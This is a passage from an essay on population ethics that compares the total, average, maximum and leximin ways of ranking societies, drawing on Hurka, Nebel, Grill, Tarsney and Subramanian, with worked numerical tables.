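The total criterion puts the larger civilisation first in every row. Participants did so only when its members were nearly as happy as the thousand people in the smaller one. When they were less happy than that, population size hardly mattered. Going from 100,000 people to a billion moved the gut reaction by a fifth of a point. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people want the average to reach some minimum. The experiment cannot distinguish this from Huemer's diagnosis, which predicts the same figures because people fail to register the difference between 100,000 and a billion. It also did not test the Repugnant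 Conclusion itself, since a life at 50 is far better than one barely worth living.

The researchers also tested mere addition. Participants compared 1,000 people at 100 with the same thousand plus another thousand at 10, living too far away for the two groups ever to meet. They leaned against adding the extra people, with means of 2.71 on gut reaction and 3.39 on reflection. Yet they agreed in general terms that it was good for happy people to come into existence, even if they would be less happy than average. When the existing thousand people were at −100, participants preferred to add another thousand at −90, which raises the average by creating a thousand people in agony. These answers are hard to treat as evidence about what is really better. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) raises another doubt, that the utilitarian framing leaves out much of what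 makes human lives go well.

By contrast, a later experiment found more support for the total than for the average. In *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) gave 115 British adults 22 rounds in which to divide a budget that determined the quality of health of people in two groups. In some rounds one group did not yet exist, and participants decided whether to create it. Allanson and Robson estimated which rule best fitted each person's choices, and classed 63.3% as maximising a total and 21.5% as maximising an average. They also found that 54.4% had a critical level above zero, meaning that they would not create people whose health would fall below some minimum.

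The sample is small, and a minimum level of health is not the same as a minimum level of welfare. The results also don't support the plain sum. The "total" in the fitted rule could give extra weight to people in worse health, and it did for nearly everyone, often by a great deal. Allanson and Robson classed only 1.3% of participants as mainly seeking the most health overall.

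## The average: welfare per person

Participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments focused far more on how happy the members of a civilisation were than on how many there were. Under the average criterion, population size does not matter at all. If everyone in a society gained a double with the same welfare, total welfare would double but the average would not change.

The idea dates back at least to the time of Sidgwick, who argued against it. He observed that political economists of Malthus's school often seemed to assume that the best population was the one with the highest average happiness (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*). Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, describes a near consensus among philosophers that the view is absurd, but argues that it is the one to endorse in a field where every theory seems to have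 unpalatable implications.

### What the average measures

Unlike the total, the average distinguishes a society of excellent lives from one that merely has a great many people. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, sees this as its main attraction and argues that if a large society has a high average, many of its members must be living very good lives. That holds only if there is some limit to how well one life can go, since a utility monster could raise the average of a miserable society just as it raises the total. The average also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because however many people have a welfare of 0.1, their average is still 0.1.

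John Q arrives at the average by thinking about the choices that families and governments face. If a couple has a child, the child's welfare counts as much as anyone else's. If they don't, John Q thinks it is nonsensical to give any weight to a child who doesn't exist. So if everyone in the smaller family would be better off than everyone in the larger one, the couple should choose the smaller family. According to *Utilitarianism* (2026), the classical utilitarians also counted the children who would actually be born but not hypothetical extra people.

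This argument is weaker than it seems, because a supporter of the total also gives no weight to a child who does not exist, since that child adds nothing to the sum. The two sides disagree about what to do when the child does exist, particularly about whether the child's good life can make up for lower welfare in the rest of the family. John Q's judgement that it cannot is reasonable, but it is the point in dispute.

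Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, offers a reason for averaging. On this account, one society is better than another if the first is better for its members than the second is for its members. We can test this by comparing each person in one society with each person in the other and averaging the differences in welfare.

We can compare the societies (2, 8) and (1, 8, 12) person by person. In the first society, the person at 2 is 1 point above the person at 1 in the second, 6 below the person at 8 and 10 below the person at 12, which averages −5. The person at 8 is 7 above the person at 1, level with the person at 8 and 4 below the person at 12, which averages 1. The mean of −5 and 1 is −2, so the members of (2, 8) are on average 2 points worse off than the members of (1, 8, 12). Subtracting one ordinary average from the other gives the same answer, 5 − 7 = −2. We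 never needed the sum of different people's welfare. Nebel compares this to temperature, where adding up several Celsius readings gives a meaningless number but averaging them does not.

A supporter of the average can reject the picture of society as a single person with a single store of welfare. Rawls, who objected to that picture, did not make this objection to the average. But under the average, one person's large gain can still offset many other people's small losses, exactly as it can under the total when the population is fixed. Anyone who objects to this under the total should also object to it under the average.

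Averaging can also help with infinite populations. If infinitely many people live at 2 in one world and at 1 in another, both totals are infinite, so neither is larger. Nebel takes the average of the first n people and finds the value it approaches as n grows, which is 2 for the first world and 1 for the second. But the result can depend on the order in which people are listed. If infinitely many people are at 2 and infinitely many at 0, a list that alternates between them has an average of 1. Listing the same people with two at 2 for every one at 0 gives an average of 4/3. Nebel acknowledges that the average may do worse in infinite cases he doesn't consider.

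### What happens when one person is added

Suppose n people have an average of a, and one more person comes into existence at level u without affecting anyone else. The average changes by

(u − a) / (n + 1)

Under the average view, adding a person with welfare u improves the society if u is above the existing average and makes it worse if u is below. The average works like a critical level that changes with the society. If everyone is at 100, adding a person at 90 counts as a loss, but if everyone is at −100, adding a person at −90 counts as a gain. Most objections to the average view come from this dependence on the existing average.

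Many people think that creating someone is morally neutral if it makes no difference to those already alive. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) examines whether the average, among other theories, can accommodate that intuition. The plain average can do so only when the new person's welfare equals the existing average.

The formula also has odd consequences for parents. In one of Nebel's examples, a person with welfare 4 can have a child who would live at 6, but the parent would fall to 3. The average would rise from 4 to 4.5, so having the child is better, even though it is worse for the parent and the child would have missed nothing by not existing. Nebel replies that people may be free to put their own good first, within limits, even when another outcome would be better. This reply helps less in the opposite case, where having a child would raise the parent from 4 to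 5 and the child would live at 2. The average would fall to 3.5, so the outcome ranks lower even though the parent gains and the child has a life worth living.

### One person against eight billion

Judged by average welfare, a society of one person at 100 is better than a society of eight billion people at 99. When population size varies, a smaller group with a slightly higher average always ranks above a larger one, however many good lives the larger group contains. In *Parfit's Puzzle*, Kitcher presents this problem, that averaging can favour a world of only one or two people, alongside the Repugnant Conclusion.

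John Q rejects the example because humans are social animals. A castaway does not live well, so the world with one person at 100 could not exist. People also never choose between whole populations in the abstract. They can, however, have fewer children, and John Q expects that if families make their own choices, the world's population may gradually fall from billions to hundreds of millions while living standards rise. Below a certain population, which one estimate puts at 100 million, a modern civilisation would no longer be sustainable, and people might then need encouragement to have more children.

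That answers the castaway case, but the average still ranks a hundred million people at 81 above eight billion at 80, and human sociability doesn't rule out that comparison. This result is less obviously bad than the one with a single person. Someone who thinks a smaller, slightly happier humanity is a reasonable aim may be content with it.

Grill accepts even the extreme case in which only one happy person lives at a time and clones herself on her deathbed. If such a world seems to lack something, Grill suggests, it may lack culture, diversity and complexity rather than welfare. We can check this by imagining that we add exact copies of existing lives, which would bring more welfare but little else of value. If the copies seem to add less than the same number of new and different lives, welfare was not all we cared about. This is a good test, but it will not persuade someone who thinks a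 second planet of happy people would be worth having even if it duplicated the first. For such people, Grill proposes a separate bonus for population size, which might, for example, stop growing after the first million births in each period.

### Does the average favour killing unhappy people?

Removing a below-average number from a list raises its average. Many writers have concluded that the average criterion favours killing anyone less happy than average. *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) shows that this conclusion depends on what we average, and distinguishes six theories that could all be called average utilitarianism.

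His example is a very happy world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900. To fill in the details, suppose there are ten people, all born at the same time, and each would live for 80 years.

| | The tenth person lives to 80 | The tenth person dies at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime welfare of each of the other nine | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Lifetime welfare of the tenth person | 72,000 | 36,000 |
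| Average happiness per year among the living, after year 40 | 990 | **1,000** |
| Average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lived | **79,200** | 75,600 |

The death raises the average among the people alive at each moment, but it lowers the average over whole lives, because the person who died still counts, with less lifetime welfare. Welfare levels here measure whole lives, so the charge fails against the average criterion as this debate usually defines it. An early death can still raise the average if the rest of the person's life would lower its overall value. Grill points out that an earlier death is plausibly better in such a case, though this does not mean that anyone should bring it about.

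Hurka raises a more theoretical objection, asking why this version of the average should add up happiness across the years of a life but average it across people. Averaging across both would be more uniform, but it would bring back the problem that killing people can raise the average. Someone who has had 1,000 units a year and can expect 900 a year from now on would lower their own yearly average by staying alive.

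Hurka doubts that anyone can justify adding up welfare within a life but averaging it across lives, but Nebel's account of the average suggests a justification. A longer good life is better for the person who lives it, while a larger population need not be better for anyone. If what matters is how well things go *for* people, it makes sense to add within lives but not across them. Those who think the amount of welfare matters, whoever has it, will find this no more convincing than the rest of the case for averaging.

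### Adding bad lives

If a world contains only one person, who lives in torment at −100, adding a million people at −99 raises the average to about −99.000001. On the average view, the world with a million more tormented people is therefore better, and it would still be better if the original person fell to −101. Nebel gives a similar case and calls the verdict absurd.

Participants in a study by Caviola and colleagues made a similar choice, but it is hard to justify, because each added person would have a life worse than no life at all and would make nothing better for the person already there.

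The average also has a problem when existing lives are good. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist formulated what later became known as the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good lives. Critical-level utilitarianism implies this when the good lives fall below its fixed level, and the average implies it when they fall below the existing average. If 100 people have a welfare of 50, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 49.4, while adding 100 people at 40 lowers it to 45, so adding the one bad life ranks higher.

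| People added | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5,000 | 50 |
| One person at −10 | 4,990 | **49.4** |
| Two people at 10 | 5,020 | 49.2 |
| One person at −1,900 | 3,100 | 30.7 |
| 100 people at 10 | **6,000** | 30 |

Adding one person with a bad life lowers the average by about 0.6 points, while adding 100 people with good lives lowers it by 20, so adding the bad life is better by this measure. The result would be the same if only two people at 10 were added instead of 100. With 100 people at 10, the one bad life could be as low as −1,900 and still be the better addition, if lives can get that bad.

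This happens because one bad life barely changes the average of a large group, however terrible it is for the person living it, while many below-average lives change it a lot. A supporter could object that nobody should want to add either group, and the average does rank adding nobody first, but that does not help when adding nobody is not an option. Grill concedes that lives with negative welfare are always bad in themselves, and concludes that averaging suits only good lives and that bad ones need another method.

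### The ancient Egyptians

The relevant average includes everyone who ever lives, even people who died long ago. Suppose everyone in history is at 10 except the ancient Egyptians, and you could have a child who would also be at 10. If the Egyptians were at 9, the average without your child is just below 10, so your child would raise it. If the Egyptians were at 11, the average is just above 10, so your child would lower it. The change would be tiny, but only its direction matters for whether having the child makes the world better.

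*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces the objection to Jeff McMahan, who raised it in 1981. Parfit introduced the example of the Egyptians in *Reasons and Persons*, where he wrote that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

Hurka describes a case where the past matters much more. Lives so far have each contained 100,000 units of happiness, on a scale where the best real lives today reach 1,000. Then the climate changes, winter disappears, and future lives will each contain only 90,000. If as many people live after the change as before it, the average over all of history falls to 95,000. Judged by the average, it would be better for humanity to die out, even though every future person would have a life ninety times as good as the best lives we know.

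Nebel avoids this problem by separating the question of which world is better from the question of what to do. He proposes that what we have most reason to do, as far as welfare is concerned, depends only on the people our choice affects, so the Egyptians no longer count. If your child would affect nobody else, you are comparing a population of one person at 10 with a population of nobody, and the average of no numbers is undefined. You therefore have no welfare-based reason either to have the child or not to have it, which is much closer to the intuition that creating people is neutral.

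The proposal has a drawback when people make several choices in a row. Suppose ten billion people live at 100 and can bring a trillion people into existence at 1 without affecting themselves. The proposal permits this because the choice affects only the newcomers. Now suppose that everyone could move to level 2. This choice affects everybody and would raise the average from about 1.98 to 2, so they must take it. Together, the two choices lead from ten billion excellent lives to about a trillion poor ones, which is far worse as judged by the average itself. Nebel finds this undesirable but not implausible, though it means that people who follow the rule can reach something very like the Repugnant Conclusion without ever judging it to be better.

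Extinction also poses a problem for the average. If people today are at 4 and their descendants would be at 9, the average rises if humanity continues, but only the descendants are affected, so nobody has a reason to continue. Nebel responds with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that much of what we value in our own lives depends on humanity having a future. If the prospect of extinction would lower people today from 4 to 2, they are affected too, and the average gives a reason to continue.

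For bad lives, Nebel considers a revised ranking called asymmetric utilitarianism. If two societies both have averages of zero or above, the one with the higher average is better. If only one has a negative average, it is worse. If both averages are negative, the one with the higher *total* is better. A society with one person at −100 is now better than a society with that person and a million others at −99, since the totals are −100 and −99,000,100.

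This removes the most extreme result but leaves others. Take a person at 10. Adding someone at −5 gives an average of 2.5. Raising the first person to 11 and adding six people at 1 gives an average of about 2.43. On the revised view, the society with the miserable life is still better, and ignoring unaffected people doesn't change this, since the first person is affected. Among societies with negative averages, switching to totals makes ten billion people at −100 better than two trillion at −1, which Nebel also finds repugnant, though less so than the original Repugnant Conclusion. He does not endorse the view, but he thinks it deserves serious consideration if nobody has another explanation for why it is wrong to create miserable lives.

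### Averaging each generation separately

Grill takes a different approach to the Egyptians and changes the ranking itself. Instead of one average over all of history, we calculate an average for the people born in each year and add these up:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ

Here a₁ is the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in year 1, and so on up to the last year, t. A child born today affects only the average for this year, however well off people were in ancient Egypt. Each further year of good lives adds to the sum, so a long future for humanity is better than a short one. Tarsney and colleagues note that economists who study climate policy often use formulas of this kind, partly out of convenience and tradition.

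The reason for grouping people by year of birth is that more obvious methods, as Grill shows, again make early deaths an improvement. Suppose each person's lifetime welfare counted in every year they were alive, and two people were born in the same year. One lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other could live to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50, or die at 70 with 48.

| | Second person lives to 80 | Second person dies at 70 |
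|---|---|---|
| Average in each of the first 70 years | 70 | 69 |
| Average in each of the last 10 years | 70 | 90 |
| Sum over 80 years | 5,600 | **5,730** |

The early death raises the sum even though it harms the person who dies, because a below-average life stops counting ten years sooner. Grouping people by their year of death has a similar defect. Grouping them by year of birth avoids it, because that year is fixed however long they live, so an early death can affect the sum only by lowering the person's lifetime welfare.

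Under Grill's formula, a benefit to a future person counts for less the more people are born in the same year. If you set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people will be born that year as you expected, the benefit counts for half as much. Grill thinks this is acceptable for future people, whose welfare we may care about only collectively. We hope that people born in 2100 will have good lives, but not that there will be a great many of them. He finds it implausible for people who already exist, because their welfare matters in itself. He therefore limits the formula to future people with good lives, and leaves the question of how to combine its result with the value of everyone else's welfare to a further theory.

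Adding up the averages also brings back a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, with years in place of people. Five million years in which everyone lives at 1,000 are worth the same as five billion years in which everyone lives at 1. Hurka pointed out this kind of result in 1982. Grill is prepared to accept it because he thinks a long future for humanity is a more natural thing to value than a large population. For those who are not, he suggests giving extra weight to high averages, so that it takes a much longer period of low averages to match them.

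### Improving the sum by making everyone worse off

Tarsney and colleagues doubt that Grill has avoided the problem of the Egyptians. When a woman in ancient Mesoamerica is deciding whether to have a child, the Egyptians across the Atlantic are her contemporaries, so their welfare helps determine whether her child would make things better, even though neither society knows the other exists. If animals count, parents might have reason to avoid having a child in a year when many cicadas hatch, since their happy child would then make less difference to the average. And if there are people in distant galaxies, special relativity implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which births happen at the same time, so they could also disagree about which outcome is better.

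These cases show that being born at the same time is a poor test of whether one life should affect the value of another. Their other, more damaging objection involves two periods and three people, whom we can call Ina, Jo and Kay.

| | Jo is born early | Jo is born late |
|---|---|---|
| Ina | period 2, at 11 | period 2, at 10 |
| Jo | period 1, at 21 | period 2, at 20 |
| Kay | period 1, at 31 | period 1, at 30 |
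| Average in period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average in period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of the averages | 37 | **45** |
| Average of all three | **21** | 20 |
| Total | **63** | 60 |

The same three people exist in both outcomes, and each is one point worse off if Jo is born late. Grill's formula still ranks the late birth as better, at 45 against 37. The total and the ordinary average both rank it as worse.

Jo is worse off than Kay and better off than Ina, so moving Jo from Kay's period to Ina's raises the average in both. The problem is that the formula divides each person's welfare by the number of people born in the same period. When Jo is born early, Ina counts in full while Jo and Kay count for half each. When Jo is born late, Kay counts in full, and since Kay has the best life, the sum goes up even though Kay's welfare goes down.

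Grill noticed that moving a birth could change the value of an outcome, and defended this by saying that it is better for every generation to do well than for some to do well and others badly. That is plausible when everyone's welfare stays the same, but much harder to accept when nobody gains and everybody loses. The restriction to future people with good lives does not help either, because Ina, Jo and Kay can all be such people.

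One could deny that the same person could have been born in a different period. Then the late-born Jo is somebody else, and the same people are no longer all worse off. But Ina and Kay still lose a point each, and the only other change is that a person with a welfare of 20 exists instead of a person with 21. Tarsney and colleagues think this is hardly any easier to accept.

The argument extends to every rule that divides people into groups and adds up the groups' averages. Such a rule gives the total when each person is a separate group, and the ordinary average when everyone is in the same group. Any rule in between leads to the Repugnant Conclusion if there can be enough groups, and to the Sadistic Conclusion within a group. It can also favour making everyone worse off if people could belong to different groups in different outcomes. A supporter of averaging can avoid that last result by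 using a single average over everyone who ever lives, but then the welfare of the ancient Egyptians matters again.

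## The maximum: judging a society by its best-off person

Under the maximum criterion, a society is as good as its best life. A society with welfare levels (1, 1, 1, 100) is better than one with (99, 99, 99, 99). A single slightly better life outweighs any number of moderately good ones.

Someone can admire great achievement without judging a society only by its best-off person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) quotes Thomas Nagel, who thinks that fostering the best things a society can produce is "just as important" as spreading what is merely good enough. One could also count everyone's achievements but give extra weight to the greater ones, for example by squaring each person's level before adding. A person at 10 then counts for 100 and a person at 5 for 25, so one person at 10 counts as much as four people at 5, but less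 than five. The maximum, by contrast, ranks a society with one person at 10 above a society with a billion people at 9.9.

The philosopher most closely linked with the maximum is Friedrich Nietzsche, who cared about excellence rather than happiness. Some readers find in his work the view that excellence is what makes a life valuable and that only the most excellent lives count. One can accept either of these claims without the other.

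### Nietzsche and the few

Perfectionists think that a good life consists in excellence, such as knowledge or achievement, whether or not anyone enjoys or wants it. In *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, the Portuguese translation of a 2007 essay, Hurka (2022) argues that Nietzsche was a perfectionist who cared above all about power and strength. On this reading, the value of a society depends only on the excellence of its few best members, not on the total or average excellence of all of them.

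Hurka finds the principle throughout Nietzsche's career. In *Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874), Nietzsche wrote that humanity's only task is to produce great individuals, and that your life has the highest value if you live for "the rarest and most valuable specimens". In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he wrote that a healthy aristocracy accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of countless people, whom it reduces to slaves and tools. In a note in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he contrasted the good of the majority with the good of the few and mocked those who assume that the majority's good is worth more. In a notebook entry that editors later included in *The Will to Power*, he called the herd only a means.

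The principle would also explain why Nietzsche praised selfishness in some people and demanded self-sacrifice from others. If everyone's goal is to raise the highest level of excellence, a genius serves that goal by developing her own talents, and others by helping her.

Hurka considers whether leximax would fit Nietzsche's texts better, since it would count lesser people's achievements when the best people can achieve no more. He thinks it would not, because Nietzsche seems to give those achievements no value.

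Such a view does not depend on differences in talent. Suppose four equally talented people share 100 units of resources, and each person's excellence is the square root of what they receive.

| Allocation | Levels of excellence | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 units each | 5, 5, 5, 5 | **20** | 5 |
| Everything to one person | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | **10** |

Judged by the maximum, it is better to pick one of the four people at random and give that person everything, even though this halves the total. Hurka calls the view extremely radical for this reason.

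In a similar example in *Nietzsche’s cultural elitism*, Rowthorn (2017) suggests that if a million equally able people had £1 million between them, giving ten of them £100,000 each would probably produce more greatness than giving everyone £1. The maximum isn't needed to reach this conclusion, because the total also favours the ten if £1 is too little to help anyone achieve anything.

### Did Nietzsche hold this view?

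Walter Kaufmann, a translator and biographer of Nietzsche, thought that Nietzsche cared only about great individuals because he took most lives to have no value, however many are added together. On that reading, Nietzsche could have been judging a society by the total value of its members' lives. Hurka replies that the passage about aristocracy is evidence against this reading, because a society can reduce people to tools only if they could have been something more.

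Stanley Cavell and James Conant proposed a much more egalitarian reading. Conant argued that "exemplars" is a better translation of Nietzsche's word *Exemplare* than "specimens". A specimen suggests a separate and superior kind of being, whereas an exemplar is a role model who has developed something we all have. On this reading, great people matter because they inspire others to improve themselves. Society could not maximise genius by favouring a few, since the kind of genius Nietzsche cared about is "already perfectly distributed".

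The text gives this reading little support. Hurka points out that Conant stops quoting mid-sentence, just before Nietzsche adds that one should *not* live for the good of the majority, whose members he considers the least valuable individually. Shortly before that, Nietzsche uses *Exemplare* for ordinary plants and animals, where the word doesn't mean "role models". Rowthorn counts 33 uses of "genius" in the essay and finds only one, near the beginning, that easily fits the idea that everyone has it.

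*Nietzsche as perfectionist* (Rutherford, 2018) raises a more serious challenge by denying that Nietzsche assigned everyone the same goal. In Rutherford's reading, Nietzsche describes a "noble type" of person who creates an ideal of life, gives it value and judges other things by it. Other people cannot share this ideal, so it does not provide a common measure for ranking societies. The passage about aristocracy is compatible with this reading, since it concerns how an aristocracy sees itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy* (2004) takes a position between the two, attributing to Nietzsche an implicit theory of the good roughly like Hurka's, but no political philosophy. In its account, he wanted to free exceptional people from the false belief that conventional morality was good for them, not to redesign society.

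Hurka's argument is stronger than Conant's, but Nietzsche could have valued only the few without having a rule for comparing whole societies. We can judge the rule on its merits whether or not he held it.

### Rawls's objection

Rawls cited the lines about "specimens" in 1971 as an extreme case of perfectionism, which he defined as the view that institutions should maximise human excellence in art, science and culture. His main objection was that people disagree about what excellence is. Someone who might turn out to have an unpopular religion or way of life would not agree to a principle that could sacrifice their freedom to another person's standard of excellence. Under the principles of justice in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), society may restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty, and social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of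 the least advantaged. Both requirements rule out keeping slaves so that an aristocracy can write better poetry.

This objection applies equally to a state that forces people to serve the *total* amount of excellence, so it is not specifically an objection to counting only the top. It also concerns what institutions may do, so one could agree with Rawls that nobody should be forced to support a genius and still think the society with the greatest genius is the best one.

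Rowthorn attributes something close to this combination to Nietzsche. Rowthorn argues that in *Schopenhauer as Educator*, Nietzsche wanted people to support great artists and thinkers voluntarily and the state to stay out of culture, so Rawls was wrong to see a threat to justice. This reading is plausible for that essay but hard to reconcile with what Nietzsche wrote about slaves and tools in *Beyond Good and Evil*.

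### Excellence and happiness

Nietzsche's version of the maximum is about excellence. Applied to happiness, the principle is that society should make its happiest people as happy as possible. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, sees "no appeal whatever" in that idea, though he can understand why someone who values excellence might care most about the most excellent lives.

Hurka explains this by saying that we tend to think a person can have enough happiness. If you have had a good lunch and feel content, nobody does anything wrong by failing to bring you a free chocolate bar. We do not think this way about excellence. A Bach who could write respectable music with little effort should not stop there, and under the Olympic motto, being reasonably fast is not enough. In his essay on Nietzsche, Hurka adds that people often think a sporting or artistic career is better if it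 ends soon after its peak, but nobody thinks extra happy moments make a life worse.

This explains why Bach should develop his talent as far as he can, but it does not show that lesser composers' work is worthless or that they should give it up to help him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about art. Seeing a Picasso may be better than seeing a Braque, but it is hard to believe it is infinitely better. If Picasso's achievement is rated 100 and Braque's 99, the maximum gives Braque's no weight.

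Part of the principle's appeal may also come from the benefits to everyone else. Millions of people can enjoy one composer's music, whereas one person's happiness usually benefits strangers less. Hurka thinks we can set these benefits aside and still feel that Bach ought to develop his talent. He may be right, but it is much harder to feel that a thousand people should give up their projects for a symphony that nobody will hear.

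The maximum also depends on what counts as a person's good. *Nietzsche and Value* distinguishes two ideals in Nietzsche, a person's own flourishing and achievements that are great in their own right. Someone can have one without the other, as when a painter produces masterpieces but has a wretched life. If the masterpieces count, the maximum ranks societies by their greatest achievements, which may be reasonable to care about but don't measure how well off anyone is. The principle loses most of its appeal if it measures the painter's own welfare instead.

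Hurka does not accept the maximum even for excellence. He describes its appeal as real but disturbing. His own version of perfectionism aims at the greatest development of all human beings. For cases where population size varies, he has defended a rule between the total and the average, under which each additional person adds less than the one before.

Giving greater excellence extra weight, but not all the weight, is easier to accept, but it still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. If we square each person's level before adding, ten billion people at 100 are worth 100 trillion. Each person at 0.1 is worth 0.01, so more than ten quadrillion people at 0.1 would be better than the ten billion at 100. With the plain total, anything over ten trillion would be enough.

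### Gains and losses below the top

The plain maximum violates strong Pareto. Leximax fixes this by breaking ties. It ranks (100, 90, 90, 90) above (100, 1, 1, 1), which the maximum treats as equal. If someone gains and nobody loses, at least one value in the ranked list rises and none falls, so leximax always counts the change as an improvement. It also satisfies separability.

These are the same advantages that leximin has over maximin, and leximax is leximin's mirror image. If we change the sign of every welfare level, leximin ranks societies in the reverse of their original leximax order. The two rules are so alike formally that one theorem, which assumes that welfare levels are comparable but gains and losses are not, leaves both as the only options.

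Leximax shares leximin's problem with continuity too. It ranks (10, 9) above (10, 0), but (9.999, 9) below it.

Both versions of the principle are elitist. They favour taking 5 units of welfare from the worse-off person in (10, 50) and giving them to the better-off one, which leaves (5, 55). They would even favour a transfer that lost most of the welfare and left (0, 50.1). Leximax also favours transfers from worse-off to better-off people below the best-off person. It ranks (10, 40, 50) above (20, 30, 50), while the plain maximum ranks them equally.

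The losses can be enormous. Suppose 1,000 people are all at 50, and then one rises to 51 while the other 999 fall to 0. Total welfare drops from 50,000 to 51, yet this is an improvement under both versions. Under the total criterion, a utility monster must gain more than everyone else loses for the sacrifice to be an improvement, whereas here it is enough for the best-off person to gain a single point.

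These rules also don't protect whoever is currently at the top. Both rank (0, 51) above (50, 49), even though the first person, who was better off, drops from 50 to 0. Someone who supports the maximum out of respect for an existing genius would therefore have to accept ruining that genius to produce a slightly greater one.

### Adding people

When population size varies, the maximum avoids two conclusions that cause serious problems for the total and the average. It never ranks a large population at 0.1 above a small one at 100, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. It also never ranks adding people with bad lives above adding people with good ones, because adding good lives always produces at least as high a maximum.

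A drawback of the maximum is that it treats very different outcomes as equally good. If one person is at 100, adding a million people makes no difference, whether they are at −50 or at 90. Leximax can distinguish these cases, but it needs a rule for comparing populations of different sizes. A simple rule is to add zeros to the shorter list of welfare levels until both lists are the same length, so that adding a good life is an improvement and adding a bad one makes things worse.

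| Society | Total | Average | Maximum | Place under leximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 100 | 100 | **100** | **100** | **First** |
| One person at 100 and a million at −50 | −49,999,900 | about −50 | **100** | Second |
| A million people at 99 | **99,000,000** | 99 | 99 | Third |

The maximum and leximax rank one person at 100 above a million people at 99, and so does the average. But the maximum and leximax keep this ranking even if the first society also contains a million people whose lives are worse than nothing, while everyone in the second has an excellent life. This is a very clear counterexample to both rules. Leximax's tie-breaking does not help, because the highest levels, 100 and 99, are not tied.

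A supporter of the maximum might still want a large population, because more births make it more likely that someone reaches the highest level. If one birth in a billion produces such a person, a population of eight billion has a better than 99.9% chance of including at least one, while a population of 100 million has a chance of about 10%. The extra people would matter only because they raise this chance, though, and the ranking would be the same even if everyone else lived in misery.

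### Despotism without elitism

One extremely good life can also outweigh billions of others under criteria that count everyone. Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two "Despotic" Conclusions in Population Ethics*, shows this for critical-level utilitarianism. Suppose the critical level is 5, and we can add either ten billion people at 50 or one extremely well-off person. The ten billion contribute 45 points each, or 450 billion in total, so adding one person just above 450,000,000,005 is better. Subramanian calls this the "Despotism of the Best-Off" and finds it unacceptable.

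The total criterion has the same implication, with a threshold of 500 billion. These thresholds matter because under the maximum, a person at 51 would be enough. If lives cannot go better than 100, one person contributes at most 95 under critical-level utilitarianism, while three people at 50 contribute 135. As with the utility monster, the result is troubling only to the extent that a life that good is possible.

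Giving less weight to gains for people who are already well off can remove the problem altogether. Subramanian considers a version of critical-level utilitarianism in which a person at level u contributes

(uʳ − cʳ) / r

where c is the critical level and r is at most 1 and, for this formula, not zero. If r is 1, this is the ordinary u − c. The lower r is, the less an extra point counts for someone who is already well off. If r is −1 and c is 5, a person at 50 contributes 0.18, and nobody can contribute as much as 0.2 however well their life goes. Two people at 50 are therefore a better addition than any single person.

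Subramanian wants a stronger principle, the "Maximum Numbers Principle". It applies when we choose between adding two groups, where everyone within a group is at the same level and both levels are above the critical level. The group with better lives is the better addition only if it has at least as many people as the other. Suppose one group has a million people at 1.1 times the critical level, and the people in the other are at 10,001 times that level. The second group is the better addition only if it has at least a million people too.

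| r | How many people the better-off group needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | about 490 |
| −1 | about 91,000 |
| −10 | about 610,000 |
| −50 | about 990,000 |

The number approaches a million, as the principle requires, only as r falls without limit. Subramanian identifies this limit with maximin, which judges each group by its worst-off member, and derives a "Despotism of the Worst-Off". For example, with a critical level of 5, adding one person at 11 would be better than adding a million people of whom 999,999 are at 90 and one is at 10.

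This second result does not follow. The formula approaches maximin only when the two groups are the same size. When r is very low, everyone well above the critical level contributes almost the same amount, so for groups of different sizes the rule comes close to counting the people in each. It ranks the group of a million higher whatever r is, because one person at 90 contributes more than the person at 11, and the others in the group all add to that.

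Comparing the lowest levels directly ranks the person at 11 first, but it also ranks one person at 90 above a million people at 10, which violates the Maximum Numbers Principle. That principle is doubtful anyway, because it ranks 1,000,001 people barely above the critical level over a million people whose lives are a hundred times as good. It gives the number of people the same absolute priority that the maximum gives to the best-off person.

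## Maximin and leximin: judging a society by its worst-off people

Maximin ranks societies by the welfare of their worst-off person, so it ranks a society with welfare levels (5, 5, 5, 5) above one with (4.9, 90, 90, 90). Leximin gives the same ranking whenever the lowest levels differ. If they are equal, it compares the second-lowest levels, then the third-lowest, and so on until it finds a difference.

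Maximin and leximin favour many moderate lives over a few very happy ones when the few are happy at the expense of the worst-off person. But once the lowest levels differ, the rest of the distribution makes no difference. Both rules therefore rank (5, 5, 5, 100) above (4.9, 90, 90, 90), so they prefer one excellent life and three poor ones to three excellent lives and one poor one.

### Leximin step by step

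Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have the levels (9, 2, 5) in society S and (6, 6, 2) in society T. To compare the two by leximin, we sort each list from lowest to highest, which gives (2, 5, 9) and (2, 6, 6), and then go up the lists until they differ. They first differ in the second position, where S has 5 and T has 6, so T is better by leximin.

| Position | S | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 2 | Tie, so move up |
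| Second lowest | 5 | **6** | T is better |
| Highest | 9 | 6 | Not needed |

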